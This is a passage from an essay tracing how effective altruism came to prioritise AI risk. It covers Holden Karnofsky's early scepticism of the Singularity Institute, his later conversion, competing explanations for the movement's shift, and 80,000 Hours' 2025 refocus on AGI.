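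His third objection was that the Institute was preparing for one very specific future, in which AI suddenly leapt from narrow skills to general intelligence. He had made this point a year earlier to Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn wanted researchers to develop hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it started to misbehave, but admitted that nobody could say when anyone would need them. Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

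Karnofsky was less sceptical about the danger than this may suggest. He wrote that he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment if the only objections had been people's doubts that such AI was coming soon or would be powerful enough to threaten humanity.

Much of his critique was about the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements and few measurable goals, and its supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080, someone stole $118,803 from it. Karnofsky thought that, for the time being, withholding donations would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving. But he still thought the cause was promising, and suggested that donors who cared about extinction put their money into a fund for organisations that might come along later.

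He posted all this on LessWrong rather than GiveWell's blog because he thought everyone interested would see it there. A donor who read only the blog would have missed a long discussion of AI by one of GiveWell's founders. This looks a little like the separation of audiences Gleiberman describes, except that the founder was using the insiders' forum to argue against giving to the main AI charity.

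### How the Institute answered

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute and agreed with many of the complaints, especially about how badly the organisation had once been run. Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response. In the comments under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser designated three texts, totalling 13,940 words, as that response.

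Muehlhauser argued that AI differed from other existential risks because solving it could help solve the rest. Protecting humanity from engineered diseases would help only until the next dangerous technology appeared, whereas a safe and very capable AI might also prevent later disasters.

Yudkowsky replied separately that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to trust the tool. He also disputed that software normally waits for a person's approval before acting. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds, because asking a person each time would be slow and pointless.

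Karnofsky thanked them both but still disagreed. He thought that the broader the Institute made its mission, the more impressive its staff needed to be. Some readers were also unconvinced, including one who summed up most of the reply's arguments as an admission that the Institute was bad but would improve.

### Valuing the far future without putting extinction first

Karnofsky had more sympathy for longtermist ideas than for the Institute. In GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (July 2014), he broadly accepted that most of the good people do may come from their effects on later generations. This made him more interested in scientific research and in preventing global catastrophes. Without this view, he wrote, he would probably have favoured helping the world's poor, and would have been far more interested in animal welfare.

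But he denied that valuing the future, however highly, made preventing extinction the obvious priority. He thought people who took solid opportunities to do some good had a much better record of improving the future than people who acted on theories about it. His examples ranged from the steam engine to the many small contributions that added up to economic growth. Work with visible results also teaches people more, because they find out when they are wrong. So even a donor who cared enormously about future generations could reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities.

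The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that Karnofsky had overlooked a very solid way to help the future, saving money for later people to spend. Karnofsky answered that he would find it very hard to write instructions that would lead people to spend the money well in a hundred years.

Beckstead had started from a similar premise in his 2013 thesis and concluded that shaping the far future was overwhelmingly important. So in 2014 two of the movement's leading thinkers agreed that future people mattered a great deal but disagreed about what to do. Karnofsky's post also makes it hard to equate longtermism with concern about AI, because he was changing his mind about AI that same year for mostly different reasons.

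### What changed between 2013 and 2016

Karnofsky had relied on the idea that experts had good reasons to ignore the Institute. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. From what they told him, most of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

In January 2014 Karnofsky and his colleagues began a brief investigation. GiveWell's overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, called it plausible that machines would be able to do many or even all cognitive tasks sometime this century. Staff had researched the overview less thoroughly than their standard recommendations. By June, Karnofsky's guess was that people were neglecting the problem and that acting on it might already help.

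Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky read the critics and didn't find them compelling. None of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools and agents, so he began to doubt that it mattered much. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had not been holding back strong counterarguments.

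He was also learning more about deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. With either method, people found it extremely hard to see how a system had reached its decisions. His hopes for a transparent machine that only gave advice now looked much less realistic.

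In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He was concerned with "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and said he was very confident that it was at least 1%. He expected AI to be good for the world on the whole, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. But he thought the problem deserved more of senior staff's time than any other cause, because the stakes were so high and so few people were working on it.

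He had never objected to acting on a 10% chance, so this was not quite the reasoning he had rejected in 2010. He had since come to trust the estimate, partly because he had talked to people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute and found that they didn't rely on infinitesimal probabilities either. They expected to be able to argue that the dangers they worried about had at least a 1% or 10% chance of happening.

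That September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from being a sceptic to "being an advocate" of work on AI risk and of effective altruist organisations. He described this change as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to support both.

### What his early scepticism means for "from the start"

Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two founders, knew the case for AI safety in 2007, the year GiveWell began. This is further evidence that AI was not absent from early effective altruism. But AI safety was not core to GiveWell then. For the next several years, Karnofsky declined to recommend the main AI charity, and for most of that time he did not think the people who had told him about AI should influence his work.

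Karnofsky's case is also difficult for Gleiberman's view of the early leaders. She could reply that he was an outsider then, and he would partly agree. He called the people he met in 2007 "pre-effective-altruists" and remembered them as more interested in rationality than in altruism. But if she excludes GiveWell's founders from the early leadership, she is describing a much smaller movement than the one most donors knew.

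Karnofsky had a reason to emphasise his old doubts, because a converted sceptic makes a good advocate, but his posts from 2010 to 2014 show that the doubts were real. They also show that little of his change of mind came from hearing a new argument. He had known the basic case for seven years when he skimmed *Superintelligence*, and he was surprised by the book's reception rather than its argument.

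### Rival explanations for the wider shift

Around 2022, members of effective altruism began asking on the movement's forum how longtermism had become so important, and their memories differed. One person, who had watched from a distance, remembered leaders driving the change. In this person's account, a minority of ordinary members from LessWrong had always cared greatly about AI, but this concern was much more common at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and from about 2015 the people who shared it won over other leaders one by one. Another thought the change might have been a natural progression, since Ord had always been concerned and 80,000 Hours had taken an early interest. A third attributed most of it to unexpectedly fast progress in deep learning and to a few prominent people becoming more worried.

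These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Main cause | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better arguments | People change their minds after studying the case, whoever their friends are | The same case persuades people only after someone famous endorses it |
| Progress in deep learning | Computer scientists outside the movement become worried at the same time | Members' views change most in years with few striking results |
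| *Superintelligence* | Readers of the book move further than similar people who haven't read it | Leaders had already put AI first before 2014 |
| A few leaders persuading the rest | Leaders change first, and the people closest to them follow soonest | Ordinary members change first |
| Money | Views follow grants, especially among people who want the grants | Views change before the grants arrive |

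Karnofsky's case fits the first explanation only loosely. He did study the arguments, but he had resisted much the same ones until other people took them seriously. Such a change can be reasonable, because someone who doubts a claim because experts ignore it should doubt it less after learning that the experts have no good answer. But his conversion is weaker evidence for the arguments than it would be if he had worked through them alone and found them sound.

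Progress in deep learning explains when people changed their views better than it explains which people did. Everyone could see that progress, yet Karnofsky found that most organisations trying to reduce the risks from AI in 2016 had links to effective altruism. People in the movement were probably readier to act because they already knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments.

The order of events suggests that leaders influenced members. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both made AI a high priority in 2016, several years before ordinary members did. But leaders may have moved first just because they worked on these questions full-time. Members could have reached the same view on their own, from the same evidence, but more slowly.

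A journalist who went to the movement's 2015 conference expecting to hear about bed nets and cage-free hens was surprised that most conversations were about AI. The main panel included Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yet in that year's survey, fewer than one in ten members put AI first. Conference-goers were therefore probably much keener on AI than other members, so dividing the movement into leaders and everyone else misses this group.

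Karnofsky was persuaded before his organisation made its large AI grants, so money is a poor explanation for his change of mind. It may explain much more of what happened afterwards, because grants create jobs, and people who want those jobs have a reason to find the cause convincing. Open Philanthropy also began funding the growth of effective altruism itself, and Karnofsky put Beckstead in charge of that work. Beckstead, who had argued for the importance of the far future since 2010, was now helping to decide which parts of the movement would grow.

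Karnofsky, who shared a house with Beckstead, thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor in his shift towards AI, though people are bad at judging such influences on themselves. Still, he had known Shulman since 2007 and argued with Beckstead in 2010 without being persuaded, so friendship alone can't have been enough.

Better evidence probably exists in staff emails and minutes from 2012 to 2016, which would show who shifted to AI first. One member of the movement suggested dating the shift in ordinary posts on its forum and comparing it with announcements by the big organisations. The same person imagined an ideal experiment in which Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom worked in different countries in 2008, rather than in Oxford, where they could influence one another. Peter Singer, who worked elsewhere and stayed with poverty and animals, may be the nearest real example, but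 he is only one philosopher and his views were already settled.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its staff thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. They also thought people had limited time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms.

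The change meant that staff would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would put less effort into building up effective altruism. They would keep their old articles online but might feature them less prominently. Jobs outside AI would stay on the job board but would have to meet a higher standard. The careers advisers had less to change than the podcast, because they already gave priority to people interested in AI, whereas the podcast had covered a wide range of subjects.

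A member called Rocky found the new direction valuable, even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation and would have preferred a separate AI project under a new name. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years earning its reputation as a place where people with different priorities could get advice, and that smaller groups could not quickly replace it. Rocky also argued that short timelines made other work more urgent. If AGI was five years away, people working to reduce the risks of nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

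A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered creating a separate website and might still do so. But the existing site didn't convey how urgent they believed AI to be, and they wanted to be honest about that. The staff member also saw less of a break with the past than Rocky did, because 80,000 Hours had told readers for years that AI was the most pressing problem. Another commenter partly agreed, saying the organisation had largely narrowed its focus to global catastrophic risks long before.

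### Whether the 2025 shift counts against "always central"

The announcement is good evidence against one version of the claim, that AI always came first at 80,000 Hours. An organisation that had always worked mainly on AI would not have needed to stop researching other careers. 80,000 Hours also said its past investment in AI had varied over time and between programmes.

The announcement is much weaker evidence about what people believed. Many of the staff already considered AI their most important priority, and 80,000 Hours reported having ranked AI risk first since 2016, nine years before it reorganised its work around AI. The announcement is also very little help in understanding 2011, when 80,000 Hours started and several of its later staff would have been at school or working elsewhere.

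Critics who suspect concealment could see the shift as the organisation finally admitting its real aim. One member who disliked the change wrote that groups building the movement had always, to some degree, measured their success mainly by how many people moved into AI careers. Another remembered getting that impression of 80,000 Hours fairly early on, but could no longer justify it and suspected it was unfair. If this was the measure all along, many people who came for general careers advice would have good reason to feel misled.

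But the explanation 80,000 Hours' staff gave for changing in 2025 is believable, because forecasts of the time until advanced AI had become shorter. In 2016, a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough for Karnofsky to call the problem urgent. By 2025, the staff thought AGI could plausibly be five years away. People who had sincerely wanted to cover several causes could have decided they no longer had time.

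### Lost range, or proved right

Some members worry that the whole movement is narrowing in the same way. One described a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. This critic accepted that organisations sometimes need a neutral name to win allies, but feared that people who play down their moral aims for long enough will forget them. They had met people who had finished a well-known course on AI safety without seeming to know that anyone worried about extinction. The critic saw comparing causes as the core of effective altruism, and thought 80,000 Hours had in effect declared the comparison finished.

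The director of 80,000 Hours' website, writing in a personal capacity, partly shared this concern but argued that AI work still needed effective altruism because nobody knows for certain which projects will help, so people have to keep questioning their plans. They may also face new moral problems that ordinary professional habits won't solve, the director added, such as what people owe to AI systems. One reader rejected this defence, calling effective altruist work on AI a "talent program" for the AI company Anthropic and saying that the movement questioned everything except its support for that company.

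The wider movement has not turned to AI as fully as 80,000 Hours has. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours mentioned the Centre for Effective Altruism as a group that still focused on building the effective altruism community, and named others that advised people on careers in animal advocacy and other causes. Some people would rather return to what MacAskill called the "classic" causes.

Other members think events have settled the argument in the AI camp's favour. In 2026 the journalist who had been surprised by the 2015 conference and criticised it in an article wrote that the article had been wrong. The journalist had doubted that AI could matter so much when mainstream scientists, banks and insurers weren't preparing for it, which is close to the reasoning Karnofsky gave up in 2015. The journalist now had much more trust in the people who had taken AI seriously early on. By then the journalist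 worked for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is a reason for some caution, although people are rarely comfortable admitting a public mistake.

The essay makes a strong case that these people were right about how important AI would become. In the discussion that followed, a reader who had also once dismissed AI agreed, but asked whether the movement's work had made AI any safer. The reader argued that companies want reliable products, so they might have done much of the same research anyway. Defenders pointed to the people the movement had trained, to independent groups that test AI systems, and to government safety institutes that it had helped to staff. Another reader raised the possibility that early warnings about powerful AI had inspired some of the people who went on to build it, and so started the race between companies sooner.
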